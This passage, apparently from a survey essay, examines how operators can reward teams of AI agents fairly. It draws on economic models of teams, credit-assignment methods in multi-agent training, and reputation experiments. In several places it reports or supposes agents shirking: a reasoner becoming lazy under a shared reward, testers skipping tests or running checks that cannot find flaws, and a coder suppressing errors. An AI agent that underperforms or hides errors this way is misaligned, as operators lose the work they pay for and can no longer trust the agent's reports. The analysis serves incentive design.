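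Holmström's theorem is about money, which is limited. A training reward is only a number, so a developer who trains agents on a shared reward can give each of them the team's full score, which satisfies step 4 for every agent. The theorem therefore can't explain why agents become lazy under a shared reward, as the reasoner did in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The difficulty there is that a single score gives little information about which agent's behaviour earned it.

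### Choosing the team size and the reward together

Instead of changing only the payment, an operator can also change the number of agents. Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, works out the best combination in a model where the operator sees only a noisy measure of joint output,

y = e_1 + … + e_n + noise.

The variance of the noise is G(n)σ², where G grows more than proportionally with the number of agents n. Each agent receives a fixed sum plus a bonus of b for every unit of y. Effort e costs it ce²/2, so it chooses e = b/c. Agents also dislike variation in their pay, to a degree r. A larger bonus therefore buys more effort but exposes the agents to more noise, and the operator has to compensate them for it. If each unit of output sells for q, the best bonus for a given team size is

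b = q / (1 + r c G(n) σ²).

If G(n) = n² and rcσ² = 1/16, the best team has four agents, each with a bonus of q/2. If the variance of the noise then quadruples, an operator that keeps all four agents should cut the bonus to q/5. An operator that cuts the team to two can leave the bonus at q/2 and earn 25% more profit than with four agents at q/5. Ray proves that this pattern holds whenever G is a power of n: changes in noise, the cost of effort or the dislike of risk affect the best team size but not the best bonus. For other forms of G, the best bonus also changes, but by less than it would if the team size were fixed. The advice to operators is to adjust the size of the team before adjusting bonuses.

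Paying four agents a bonus of q/2 each costs the operator 2q for every extra unit of output, which sells for only q. In the model, the fixed part of each agent's pay is negative, so the agents cover the shortfall by paying a fee to join. The operator is now Holmström's outsider, and once it has collected the fees, it loses money whenever the team produces more. A provider could afford such a fee but might question the operator's reasons for charging it.

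The advice also depends heavily on the assumption that agents dislike risk. If r is zero, the best bonus is q at any team size, and the model gives no reason to limit the team. Ray justifies the assumption by arguing that a very low payoff could exhaust an agent's budget and shut it down. That might be true of an agent with its own small account, but a provider with thousands of jobs can expect good and bad luck to average out. Ray also assumes that noise grows faster than the team, which is plausible because larger teams are harder to coordinate and assess, but offers no measurements of it. The results are proofs and simulated curves for identical agents, and no experiment uses language models.

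In an extension of the model, the operator hires a supervising agent that spends resources m on monitoring, which divides the variance of the noise by m. The operator can't observe m, so it pays the supervisor a bonus on the team's output too. Monitoring doesn't directly raise that output, so the supervisor monitors only to make its own pay less variable. If r were zero, it wouldn't monitor at all. When monitoring works, it makes larger teams worthwhile. If G(n) = n², hiring the supervisor is worthwhile only when the best team with it is more than twice as large as the best team without it.

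### Leave-one-out credit and the Shapley value

An operator that can estimate what each agent added can reward those contributions as well as the joint result. Suppose the coder in the repair team would produce a patch worth 40 alone, 60 with either the planner or the tester, and 90 with both. Any group without the coder is worth 0 because it produces no patch.

An agent's leave-one-out credit is the value of the full team minus the value of the team without that agent. The coder's credit is 90 − 0 = 90, and the planner and the tester each get 90 − 60 = 30. The total is 150, although the patch is worth only 90. The credits overlap because the agents depend on one another, so the same part of the value can disappear when any one of several agents leaves.

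The Shapley value avoids this double counting. Each agent's credit is the value it adds when it joins the team, averaged over every order in which the agents could join.

| Order of joining | Planner | Coder | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, coder, tester | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Planner, tester, coder | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Coder, planner, tester | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Coder, tester, planner | 30 | 40 | 20 |
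| Tester, planner, coder | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Tester, coder, planner | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Average | 13.3 | 63.3 | 13.3 |

These credits add up to 90 apart from rounding. In general, for a team N of n agents, if v(S) is the value that a group S would produce, the Shapley value of agent i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i, including the empty one.

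The Shapley value is the more natural way to divide a fixed sum, but it can discourage useful work. Suppose testing costs the tester 20 and adds 30 to the patch's value, so the team should want it done. If the operator divides the patch's total value of 90 by Shapley value, the tester gets 13.3 and is better off skipping the work. Leave-one-out credit would pay it 30. The team's value without the tester doesn't depend on how hard the tester works, so the tester receives everything its effort adds, as Holmström's fourth step requires. But the operator then has to pay out 150 for a patch worth 90, or charge fees as in Ray's model. The excess does no harm if the credit only goes into a record or a training signal.

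Shapley values also take more computation than leave-one-out credit. For a team of ten, they require testing all 1,024 possible groups, counting the empty one, whereas leave-one-out credit requires only the full team and ten teams of nine. Each group needs many runs because chance affects the results, as the unchanged reruns in the experiment by Paliskara and colleagues showed. If a tester raises the success rate from 80% to 90%, the operator needs about 100 runs with the tester and 100 without it before the difference is twice its standard error. Few operators will do that many runs for an ordinary repair, though it may be worth doing on a sample of jobs.

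Neither kind of credit measures effort. A weak tester that tries hard can earn the same credit as a strong one that skips half its tests, and only the second is free-riding. Credit also depends on the agent's role. The coder gets 63.3 because a repair team can't do without a coder, not because this coder is good. If another coder would have brought the team to 85, choosing this one added only 5. When hiring, an operator should therefore compare an agent with its likely replacement, not with having no one in the role. Observing each agent's contribution isn't always best, because leaving contributions unobserved may help to motivate an established agent that works with a newcomer.

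### How training uses credit

Developers have made the most use of credit for individual contributions. In the training methods discussed here, a model attempts each question several times, and training reinforces what it wrote in the better attempts. When agents share a reward, training also reinforces whatever an idle agent wrote in those attempts. Three recent methods add a signal for each agent's contribution.

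In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a Thinker agent writes out its reasoning on a mathematics problem and a Solver agent gives the answer. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains a planner that splits up questions requiring web searches and hands the parts to workers. Zhang and colleagues propose the third method as a remedy for their lazy reasoner. The table shows gains over comparable teams trained on a shared reward. These gains come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

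| Method | What it recomputes | Extra computation | Gain over a shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The probability of the next step with an earlier step hidden | Another pass over text the agents have already written | Average on seven mathematics benchmarks rises from 51.97 to 58.43 with a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Li and colleagues | The Solver's answer without the Thinker | A second Solver answer for each attempt | 1.0 to 2.2 points on MATH500 with four models |
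| *Who Deserves the Reward?* | The outcome with one worker's part masked | A masked version of the run for each worker | Average on four search benchmarks rises from 30.81 to 32.56 |

#### Influence on the next step

Zhang and colleagues removed the division by the number of turns and also rewarded each step for its influence on the next one. They measured this influence by hiding the step from the model, much as they had when diagnosing the laziness.

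A single measurement can depend on the exact wording, so the method averages it over all steps with nearly the same meaning, including steps from other attempts. The resulting score has a weight of 0.1 in the training signal, compared with 1 for the correctness of the final answer. With the complete method, the reasoner's influence grew during training instead of shrinking towards zero. Training also stayed stable, whereas the reward under the original method collapsed to zero after about 150 steps.

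With more exchanges between the agents, the reasoner could also get stuck on its own earlier mistakes. Zhang and colleagues therefore let it issue a restart command, which discards its previous work but keeps the planner's instructions. The reasoner earns a reward for restarting if hiding the discarded work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely. They had to use examples written partly by GPT-4o to teach the model to restart, so the gain in the table doesn't come from credit assignment alone.

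They also trained versions with one part missing. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the full method scored 62.5, compared with 52.5 without the influence credit, 55.0 with the old formula and 57.5 without restarts. On a larger set of olympiad problems, removing the influence credit again hurt most, lowering the score from 52.34 to 45.31. The team trained on a shared reward had averaged 51.97 on the seven benchmarks, less than the 55.08 of a single agent trained alone. The full method raised the team above the single agent.

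However, the influence score doesn't distinguish helpful steps from harmful ones. A tester that confidently reports a nonexistent bug may strongly influence what the coder does next, although the reward for a correct final answer discourages this. The score also measures influence only on the next step. Calculating it requires the probabilities that the model assigns to text, which a developer can get during training but an operator who rents agents from several providers usually can't.

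#### Running the job without one agent

Li and colleagues measure usefulness more directly. For each attempt by the pair, the Solver also answers the question without seeing the Thinker's reasoning. The Thinker gets positive credit if only the pair is right, negative credit if only the Solver's solo answer is right, and no credit if both are right or both are wrong. The software then rescales this leave-one-out credit for training.

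The method can't remove the Solver in the same way, because only the Solver gives an answer. So the Solver's reward mixes the joint result with its own solo result, and the joint result counts for more if the Thinker has helped on average. This also teaches the Solver to solve problems alone. As it gets better at this, the Thinker's credit falls, even if the Thinker's reasoning is as good as before.

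Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the Solver's solo result does not change the average direction in which training pushes the Thinker. The subtraction can only make the individual updates less noisy. This suggests that a shared reward may already give every agent the right incentive and merely be hard to learn from, although Li and colleagues say it can encourage free-riding.

The method probably doesn't reduce the noise in practice. The proof compares it with a raw shared reward, but the training algorithms in the experiments already subtract the average score of all attempts at the same question. Subtracting the score of a separate solo attempt from each score after that adds noise. Two equally good pieces of reasoning can receive different credit because the Solver happened to succeed alone on one of the paired attempts and fail on the other. Averaging the solo scores first would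 remove this noise, but every attempt at a question would then lose the same amount, and subtracting the group average would largely cancel that out. Any gain may come from the change to the Solver's reward instead.

The results are correspondingly modest. MATH500 has 500 problems, so a gain of 1.0 to 2.2 points amounts to 5 to 11 more correct answers, and each figure comes from one training run. On AMC23, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 25 to 35, while Qwen2.5 7B fell from 57.5 to 45. With a different training algorithm, Olmo3 7B scored 87.0 on MATH500 with the shared reward and 84.4 with counterfactual credit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their gains vary. They did not give the shared-reward teams the extra computing time that their method needed.

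The same test is useful after training. When Li and colleagues removed the Thinker from three finished pairs, accuracy fell from 61.0% to 56.4%, from 53.4% to 52.0%, and from 77.6% to 76.0%. So the Thinker contributed to accuracy in each pair, though not very much in two of them. An operator could run this test without access to a model's internals, given enough problems with known answers.

#### Masking one worker

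*Who Deserves the Reward?* gives a Shapley formula, but its method actually calculates leave-one-out credit. The software masks one worker's part of a finished run, keeps the rest, and compares the masked run's success with the original's. A worker's credit can be 1 or 0 if the original answer was right, and 0 or −1 if it was wrong. The planner receives a multiple of its workers' average credit, with negative values counted as zero, so it isn't penalized for calling a harmful worker. Every agent also receives the shared reward and a smaller reward for using its tools correctly.

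Keeping the rest of the run unchanged introduces a bias that the Solver's fresh answers avoid. After reading one worker's report, the planner may have repeated its main finding in the instructions to the next. Masking the report leaves the repetition in place, so the first worker gets too little credit. A worker can also get too much credit. If it persuaded the planner that no further search was needed, the masked run contains no alternative source, so the worker looks indispensable. An agent rewarded this way would gain from making its teammates depend on it.

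According to the paper's abstract, the average gain over multi-agent systems was 14.05%. The gain over the strongest of them, a planner and workers trained on a shared reward, was 1.75 points. Much of that gain came from MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several linked facts, where the score rose from 47.00 to 50.76. Crediting only the planner raised the score to 47.60, and crediting only the workers raised it to 48.00, so most of the improvement required crediting both. One possible reason is that better training does little for workers if the planner keeps giving them pointless tasks.

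### Work that credit misses

After training, 12.96% of the calls to workers in *Who Deserves the Reward?* had positive credit and 4.40% had negative credit. Masking any one of the remaining 83% or so did not change the outcome, so those calls got zero credit. The paper suggests that much of this work may be redundant or neutral. But zero credit is weak evidence of free-riding, because duplicated work also gets zero credit.

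Suppose two testers independently find the same bug, and fixing it adds 30 to the patch's value. Removing either tester changes nothing, so both have a leave-one-out credit of zero, but an operator that dismissed both would lose the 30. Shapley credit, calculated for the two testers with the rest of the team in place, gives them 15 each. Li and colleagues present zero credit for redundant agents as a way to discourage free-riding. It does stop an idle agent from collecting a reward, but it also withholds credit from an agent whose work a teammate happened to repeat. The first tester gets zero credit even if the second only copies its report, as long as the second would find the bug when working alone. In this case, an operator could assign credit better by checking the log for who reported the bug first than by doing any number of reruns.

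The value of a check that looks for rare flaws is hard to measure from a small number of jobs. Suppose a security check costs 10 to run and finds a serious flaw in one patch out of 200. If each flaw would have caused 10,000 in damage, the check is worth 50 per patch on average, five times its cost. But there is a 78% chance that it finds nothing in 50 patches, in which case a tester that skips it looks just as reliable and costs less. Scoring each job only as right or wrong, as the training methods do, makes this worse, since preventing a disaster counts no more than preventing a trivial error. A check may also make the coder more careful, and masking the tester's report misses this benefit because the patch has already been written. To assess such a check within a reasonable time, the operator has to plant flaws and see whether the tester finds them.

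Other contributions become visible only after the job is over. The tester might write a test that passes today and catches a bug three repairs later. Rerunning today's job without the tester gives the same patch, so the tester gets no credit for the test, or negative credit once the operator subtracts the cost. When the test later catches the bug, the credit may go to whichever tester runs it. The operator can partly fix this by recording who wrote each test and holding back some of the payment. It would still have to work out how the later repairs would have gone without the test, and by then other agents may have changed the same code.

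In cases like these it may be better to reward the work itself, as Yadav and colleagues did with their bonus for sharing information. An operator can likewise log whether a security check ran and reward the tester for running it, even if it found nothing. However, the tester might run the check with settings that could never reveal a flaw.

Teammates might notice such tricks, and in the earlier public-goods experiment agents could pay to reward or fine one another. Li and colleagues tested a milder version in training. The Thinker and the Solver each rated themselves and each other, and the ratings shifted a small part of the reward between them. This method doesn't require a second answer from the Solver. On MATH500, one pair scored 59.2 with the ratings and 57.8 with a shared reward, while another pair scored 87.0 with either. Li and colleagues warn that agents could exploit the ratings,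 so correctness still decides most of the reward.

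## When a performance record makes an agent work harder

An operator can use its estimate of each agent's contribution to decide who gets the next job, as well as how much to pay for the last one. Suppose it records every tester's results and sends its repairs to whichever tester looks best. A tester then has a reason to write extra tests only if three conditions hold. First, it must have future work to gain or lose, so a record can't motivate an agent on its last job. Second, skipping tests must worsen results often enough to show up in the record. Third, the operator must still be unsure how good the tester is, as it is with a newcomer.

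*Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) builds these conditions into a model of career concerns. Holmström used it to examine economist Eugene Fama's claim that managers often care enough about their reputations to work hard without a bonus.

### Effort that looks like ability

In the model, an agent's output on job t is

y_t = η + a_t + ε_t,

where η is its ability, a_t its effort and ε_t random noise that averages zero. Nobody knows η exactly, including the agent. The operator pays in advance, and competition from other operators makes it pay what it expects the output to be worth. Nothing the agent does on a job changes its pay for that job, so if there were only one job, it wouldn't work at all.

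When there are more jobs to come, effort pays because the operator can't tell it apart from ability. Suppose the operator expects a tester to find 10 bugs through ability and 2 more through effort. If the tester makes no effort and has average luck, it finds 10. The operator still assumes that 2 of these came from effort, so the tester looks like one whose ability is worth 8. The operator moves its estimate from 10 part of the way towards 8. How far it moves depends on the weight it gives to the new result:

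weight = variance of belief / (variance of belief + variance of noise).

The variance of belief measures how unsure the operator is about the tester's ability. If both variances are 1, the weight is 1/2. The estimate then drops from 10 to 9, and the pay for the next job drops by the same amount.

A tester that makes the expected effort finds 12 bugs on average, which leaves the operator's estimate of its ability at 10, so the effort doesn't lead the operator to overrate it. Holmström compares this to a rat race, in which the agent has to keep working because the operator would mistake reduced effort for lack of ability.

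### How the motive fades

Every result also makes the operator more certain of the agent's ability. With both variances starting at 1, the variance of its belief is 1/t before job t, so the weight on the new result is 1/(t + 1). This weight falls from 1/2 on the first job to 1/11 on the tenth.

The result of one job also affects pay on all later jobs, though by less and less as other results accumulate. One extra unit of output on job t raises the estimate of ability by 1/(t + 1) for the next job, 1/(t + 2) for the one after that, and so on. Suppose the agent values pay on each job at 90% of the same pay one job earlier. The extra unit is then worth

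0.9/(t + 1) + 0.9²/(t + 2) + 0.9³/(t + 3) + …

| Job | Variance of belief before the job | Weight on the new result | Value of one extra unit of output in later pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 1/6 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1/11 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 1/100 | 1/101 | 0.08 |

The agent keeps adding effort until the last unit costs it as much as the figure in the last column. Each unit of effort adds one unit of output, so the efficient stopping point is where the last unit costs 1. The newcomer goes past that point on its first three jobs, while the established agent stops far short of it. Holmström proves that effort keeps declining towards zero. Heinsalu corrected some of the mathematics in this part of Holmström's paper in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (2018) but found that the results remained qualitatively the same.

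The speed of the decline depends on how much the agent cares about later jobs. If it discounted them by 1% per job instead of 10%, an extra unit of output on the hundredth job would be worth about 0.59 instead of 0.08. A provider whose agent does thousands of repairs a month builds up a long record quickly, but it also has many more repairs ahead. An operator therefore can't judge how much motive is left from the number of past jobs alone.

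Noise weakens the motive most at the beginning. If the noise variance is 4 instead of 1, the weight on the first result drops from 1/2 to 1/5, while the weight on the tenth drops only from 1/11 to 1/14. Teams have this problem when an operator records only the joint result, because the operator's uncertainty about the other members acts as extra noise.

Holmström cites a study of human workers that compared age groups within the same job categories and found some evidence that younger employees were more productive. He admits that the evidence was not overwhelmingly strong, and career concerns are only one possible explanation for the difference.

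### Keeping some doubt alive

The motive disappears in the long run because ability never changes in this model. Holmström also considers an agent whose ability shifts randomly between jobs. The first result lowers the variance of the belief about ability from 1 to 1/2. If each shift has variance 1/2, the next one raises it back to 1. The weight on a new result therefore stays at 1/2, however long the record.

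With the same 10% discount, an extra unit of output is always worth 0.82 in later pay. This is less than the 1.56 in the table for a first job, because old results go out of date as ability shifts. If the agent didn't discount later pay, the value would be exactly 1 and its effort would be efficient. Fama's claim is correct in this special case, but it can fail if there is discounting or a slow start.

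A language model with fixed weights is close to the case of fixed ability. When a provider releases a new version, operators become less sure of its agent's ability, so the provider should have more reason to spend computation on the jobs that follow. But frequent updates make old results less useful for choosing agents. An operator can also restore some uncertainty by adding a newcomer to the team.

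How operators assign work also affects effort. If a slightly better reputation moves an agent from small jobs to much larger ones, the agent can gain more than its extra output is worth. Holmström concludes that agents then work too hard, much like students who compete for grades in subjects they will never use. If an operator sends nearly all its work to the top-ranked tester, testers near the top could work too hard, while those far behind may have little reason to try.

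A record can also discourage useful work. In another part of the paper, a manager proposes investment projects, and their success or failure changes what the firm believes about the manager's talent. Investing doesn't improve the manager's expected reputation but makes that reputation less predictable, so a manager who dislikes risk claims to have found no worthwhile projects. In one version, where only the manager knows a project's chance of success, even a manager who is indifferent to risk never invests. A provider worried about its record might likewise have its coder turn down difficult repairs, or suppress an error instead of attempting a proper fix. Operators could limit this by assigning the jobs themselves and comparing results only across jobs of similar difficulty.

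### Why a reputation may not last

In Holmström's model, the agent knows no more about its ability than the operator does. But a provider may know that it tests thoroughly only when this is profitable, while operators are unsure whether it always does. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that reputations based on this kind of uncertainty cannot last forever.

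Suppose some providers always test thoroughly, whatever it costs, and others want operators to think they do. Operators see only whether the patches work, which also depends on luck. If a provider of the second type always tested thoroughly too, operators would blame any failure on bad luck, so it could save money by skipping some tests. It will therefore skip tests at least some of the time, and its patches will fail slightly more often. After enough jobs, operators can tell from the failure rate which type it is, and it loses its reputation for thorough testing.

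*Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (2004), by the same economists, restates the theorem's conditions: the reputation is public, customers are uncertain about the provider's type, and everyone sees the same imperfect evidence of what the provider does. The customers are also short-lived, meaning that each cares only about its own job. The theorem covers only behaviour that the provider would stop if everyone knew its type, so thorough testing could continue if, say, the operator could check the logs and refuse to pay for skipped tests. The theorem also concerns the long run, so a provider may still benefit from a good reputation for a great many jobs before losing it.

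Both theories fit a provider better than they fit a language model reading a prompt. Whether a record affects such a model has to be tested, and two experiments had very different results.

### A reputation system that raised cooperation

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system in which agents rate one another and choose whom to deal with. After each encounter, an agent writes a short assessment of its partner, scores the partner from −1 to 1, and also assesses itself. It can then gossip about the partner to a third agent, which judges how credible the gossip is and may change its own opinion. Finally, each agent decides whether to keep the partner for future encounters. The agents make all these decisions in response to prompts, without a fixed formula.

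The experiments used 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. Their instructions described ten of them as self-interested and the other ten as altruistic. The agents played three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, while a lone defector got 5 and its partner got nothing. In the second game, agents chose whether to join a programme that saves electricity for the community but somewhat reduces their own comfort. In the third, an investor entrusted money to a partner, who could keep or break a promise about sharing the proceeds. The table gives cooperation rates as percentages, averaged over the last five rounds of five runs.

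| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93 | 85 | 98 |
| Reputation without gossip | 90 | 81 | 96 |
| Gossip without reputation | 46 | 29 | 26 |
| Neither | 9 | 19 | 17 |

Ren and colleagues repeated the prisoner's dilemma with two other models. Cooperation rose from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the networks they mapped, agents with good reputations formed dense clusters and cut off those with bad ones. In the energy game, about 90% of gossip was positive, so it probably posed little threat to free-riders, and removing it made little difference.

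Better selection of partners can't easily explain the whole effect. Even if the ten altruistic agents had always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, the ten self-interested agents would have had to cooperate 86% of the time for the overall rate to reach 93%. This assumes all agents played equally often. If isolated agents played less, part of the rise came from excluding them.

It is harder to say why the self-interested agents cooperated. They may have wanted to keep their partners, as the economic theory predicts. But in RepuNet, they also had to judge themselves on trustworthiness and willingness to help others. An agent that has just rated itself on these qualities may behave better even if no one else will see the rating. Ren and colleagues never removed just the self-assessments, so their results can't show whether the agents cooperated to keep their partners or because rating themselves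 reminded them to be good.

They also found that agents which cooperated more had better reputations, and took this as a sign that good reputations reinforce cooperation. But the agents rated one another on their behaviour, so the correlation would appear even if reputation had no effect on behaviour.

### A reputation system that did little

Reputation performed much worse in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared it with three other ways of encouraging cooperation. *CoopEval* tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each agent had instructions to maximise its own points.

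The agents played four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, players earned 2 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each chose a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price took 2 points from the other. In the trust game, a player could entrust money to a partner who could keep it all. In the public-goods game, each of three players could put 1 point into a pool that grew by half and was shared equally, so a contributor got back only half of its own point.

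Under repetition, an agent played the same partners each round and saw what they had done in the last three rounds. Under reputation, it met different partners each round. One version showed the agent its new partners' last three rounds, and a fuller version also showed the histories of the agents those partners had met. Under mediation, agents could let a program decide for them according to a public plan, such as to cooperate only if every agent had delegated. Under contracts, agents could agree to payments between them that depended on what each did. The agents proposed and voted on the terms for both mediation and contracts.

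The table puts the payoffs on a common scale, where 0 means that everyone defected and 100 that everyone cooperated.

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Public goods | Trust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 36 | 2 | 10 | 43 | 23 |
| Reputation, partners' history only | 41 | 4 | 17 | 67 | 32 |
| Repetition | 77 | 36 | 33 | 89 | 59 |
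| Mediation | 83 | 67 | 47 | 81 | 70 |
| Contracts | 84 | 71 | 88 | 78 | 80 |

Reputation helped somewhat in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. It did almost nothing in the traveller's dilemma, and it recovered at most 17% of the possible gain in the public-goods game, which is the closest of the four to team production.

This wasn't because cooperation was irrational. Tewolde and colleagues prove that all these methods can support full cooperation among selfish players if the game is likely enough to continue and, for reputation, if agents see enough history. To sustain it, each agent cooperates with those in good standing and defects against those who have broken the rule. But defecting is also rational for each agent if all the others defect, and the proof doesn't establish which outcome will occur.

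#### A bad start

In the first round under reputation, when no agent had a history yet, the models other than Gemini free-rode in the public-goods game and undercut their partners in the traveller's dilemma 50–100% of the time. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3 also often did so under repetition.

These early choices count heavily toward the scores. Agents knew that the game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, so Tewolde and colleagues gave later rounds less weight. The first three of the fifteen rounds they ran account for about half the score. A bad first round also leaves most agents with bad records, and agents defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had just defected. Defection in one round could therefore spread through the group.

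#### A good record brought little reward

Surprisingly, agents cooperated most with partners that had no history, less with those that had cooperated in the previous round, and least with those that had a bad record. This weakens the incentive to build a good record.

The comparison may exaggerate the problem. If all agents began together, only the first round included agents without a history. By the time an agent had a good record, its partners had usually seen others defect and may have become suspicious of everyone. Another model's analysis of the agents' written reasoning found uncertainty about other players' intentions in 58% of decisions under reputation. It found no appeals to reciprocity under reputation, but some under repetition. So agents seem to have used records mainly to avoid exploitation, and rarely to repay a partner's past cooperation.

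#### More history did not help

Agents scored 23 on average when an agent's record also included its partners' histories, and 32 when it didn't. The margins of error overlap, so the extra information may have been useless rather than harmful. In theory, it should make reputations fairer. If a tester refuses to cooperate with a planner that free-rides, a record of only the tester's actions makes the tester look like a free-rider too. The planner's history would show that the refusal was a punishment.

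Longer histories didn't help either. Agents in the prisoner's dilemma scored 49, 41 and 42 when they saw two, three and four past rounds of their partners' behaviour, and 54, 36 and 41 with the fuller history. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models may not handle long histories well. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that cooperation dropped with longer histories.

They also varied the chance that the game would continue, because a longer future should strengthen the incentive to protect a record. As the chance rose from 70% to 80% and then 90%, scores with the simpler history fell from 54 to 41 and then 32. With the fuller history, they were 47, 36 and 41. Each setting had only three repetitions, but there is no sign that agents cooperated to protect future earnings.

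### Why the two experiments may disagree

The payoffs are an unlikely explanation, at least in the prisoner's dilemma. In both versions, an agent gains as many points by defecting against a cooperator instead of cooperating as it gains from mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection.

Being able to choose partners seems more important. In RepuNet, an agent with a bad reputation could lose its partners, whereas CoopEval assigned partners at random. Agents in CoopEval could punish a free-rider only by defecting against it, which damaged their own records. An operator deciding which agents to hire is more like an agent in RepuNet, because it can refuse to give a bad agent more work.

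The instructions and the form of the reputation records also differed. RepuNet described half its agents as altruistic and asked all of them to assess their own trustworthiness, while CoopEval told every agent to maximise its points. RepuNet's agents read written judgements of one another, such as a comment that someone was too self-centred, whereas CoopEval's agents had to interpret a list of past moves. A plain judgement may be easier for models to act on, but the outcome would then depend on who writes it.

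Finally, Ren and colleagues measured cooperation at the end of each run, after the agents had time to sort themselves into groups, while CoopEval's scores give most weight to the beginning. Experiments that let CoopEval's agents choose their partners, and stopped RepuNet's agents from choosing theirs, would show how much partner choice matters.

### What the games leave out

Both experiments test whether agents respond to records they read in their prompts. They don't test the other two routes to effort, which are training models on their records and having providers gain or lose business. Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models earned the most, and this raised scores to 99 or more under repetition, mediation and contracts. They couldn't run the simulation for reputation because agents with constantly changing partners don't produce the table of match-ups it requires.

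The games also differ from joint work. Any agent could choose to cooperate, without skill or extra computation, and the record showed exactly what each agent had done. A tester's record would contain results that depend on its ability, its luck and the rest of the team. In Holmström's model, the operator gradually learns an agent's ability. Cooperating in the games took no skill, so neither experiment can show whether an agent slackens once its ability is well known. CoopEval also kept only the last few rounds, so its agents never acquired a long record.

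Like the records, CoopEval's contracts relied on information about what each agent had done, but they attached a payment to it immediately and worked much better. This supports paying directly for work that the operator can verify, such as a logged security check. Records would be most valuable for effort that the operator can't verify, but neither experiment covers that case.

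## Whose record to keep and who should write it

Before a record can affect an agent's future work, the operator has to decide whether to keep one for each agent or one for the whole team. With a team record, every member shares the credit for good patches and the blame for bad ones. The operator also has to decide who writes the record. The operator sees little of the work. An agent's teammates see more of it, but they may gain from misreporting it.

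### How a group's past can trap newcomers

Outsiders often judge a member by its group. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993; journal version 1996) explains how this can preserve a group's bad reputation long after the members who earned it have left. In the theory, a group's reputation reflects the average past behaviour of its members, and it matters only if outsiders see individual behaviour imperfectly. Members would have no reason to protect the group's name if outsiders saw none of their individual behaviour, and outsiders could ignore the group if they saw all of it.

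Suppose operators hire testers from a marketplace for either trusted or checked jobs. In a trusted job, the operator acts directly on the tester's report. In a checked job, skipped tests do less harm, but good tests are worth less. Of the testers, 30% always do the work, 10% never do, and 60% are opportunists that do it if they gain by it. After each round, one in ten testers leaves and a newcomer takes its place. If a tester has skipped tests before, an operator has a 50% chance of finding out, but the operator doesn't know how many jobs the tester has done. It offers a trusted job only if it is at least 75% sure that the tester will do the work. For a tester, a trusted job is worth 10 more than a checked one, skipping the tests saves 3, and each round counts for 80% of the one before.

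If all the opportunists do the work, a tester with no known lapses has a 94% chance of doing it, so that tester gets trusted jobs. An opportunist that skipped tests in every round would save 15 in total, with later rounds discounted, but would lose 20 because operators would uncover its past half the time, so it keeps working. If all the opportunists skip, a tester with no known lapses has only a 44% chance of doing the work. No one gets a trusted job, so a clean record is worth nothing and opportunists do better by skipping. Either situation can continue indefinitely with the same testers and operators.

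Which one they end up in depends on their history. Suppose the price of computation jumps for one round and every opportunist skips its tests. When the price falls again, these testers keep skipping, because further lapses don't make discovery any more likely. Operators can't distinguish newcomers, who have done nothing wrong, from older testers whose lapse went unnoticed. Even if every newcomer did the work, operators wouldn't be 75% sure of a tester with no known lapses until the seventh round. A newcomer that did the work in the first six rounds would give up savings worth 11.1 for a later benefit of at most 6.6. It therefore skips too, which leaves each later group of newcomers in the same position.

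One round of strict enforcement wouldn't end this either. The newcomers would still face five rounds of suspicion, and skipping would still be worthwhile. Tirole concludes that escaping the trap takes a minimum number of clean rounds, though he presents the difference between falling into it and getting out as an example, not a general result.

The trap depends on operators being unable to tell newcomers from older members. With AI agents, an operator can often fix this easily by recording when an agent was released or did its first job and judging recent arrivals separately. In the theory, members also make separate choices. Copies of one model with the same instructions mostly don't, so one copy's lapse is good evidence about the next, and a shared record is accurate. The trap seems more likely to catch a provider. If a provider replaces a careless tester with a better one under the same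 brand, but operators still offer only checked jobs, the provider has little reason to pay for the extra computation.

Tirole also considers groups that can expel their members. A car buyer doesn't know who built the car and relies on the manufacturer's reputation. The workers take care because the manufacturer might dismiss them for carelessness. An operator that hires a whole team from a supplier could likewise judge the team only as a whole, as long as the supplier keeps individual records and removes free-riders. If the supplier doesn't observe its agents individually either, none of them has a reason to protect the team's reputation.

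Operators also need individual records to move agents between teams. *Reputation and Professional Services* (Bar-Isaac, 2004) cites consultants who set up their own firms and lawyers who change employers as signs that a person's reputation can differ from the firm's. An operator that knows only how an agent's old team did can't take such differences into account.

### Why agents may stop helping one another

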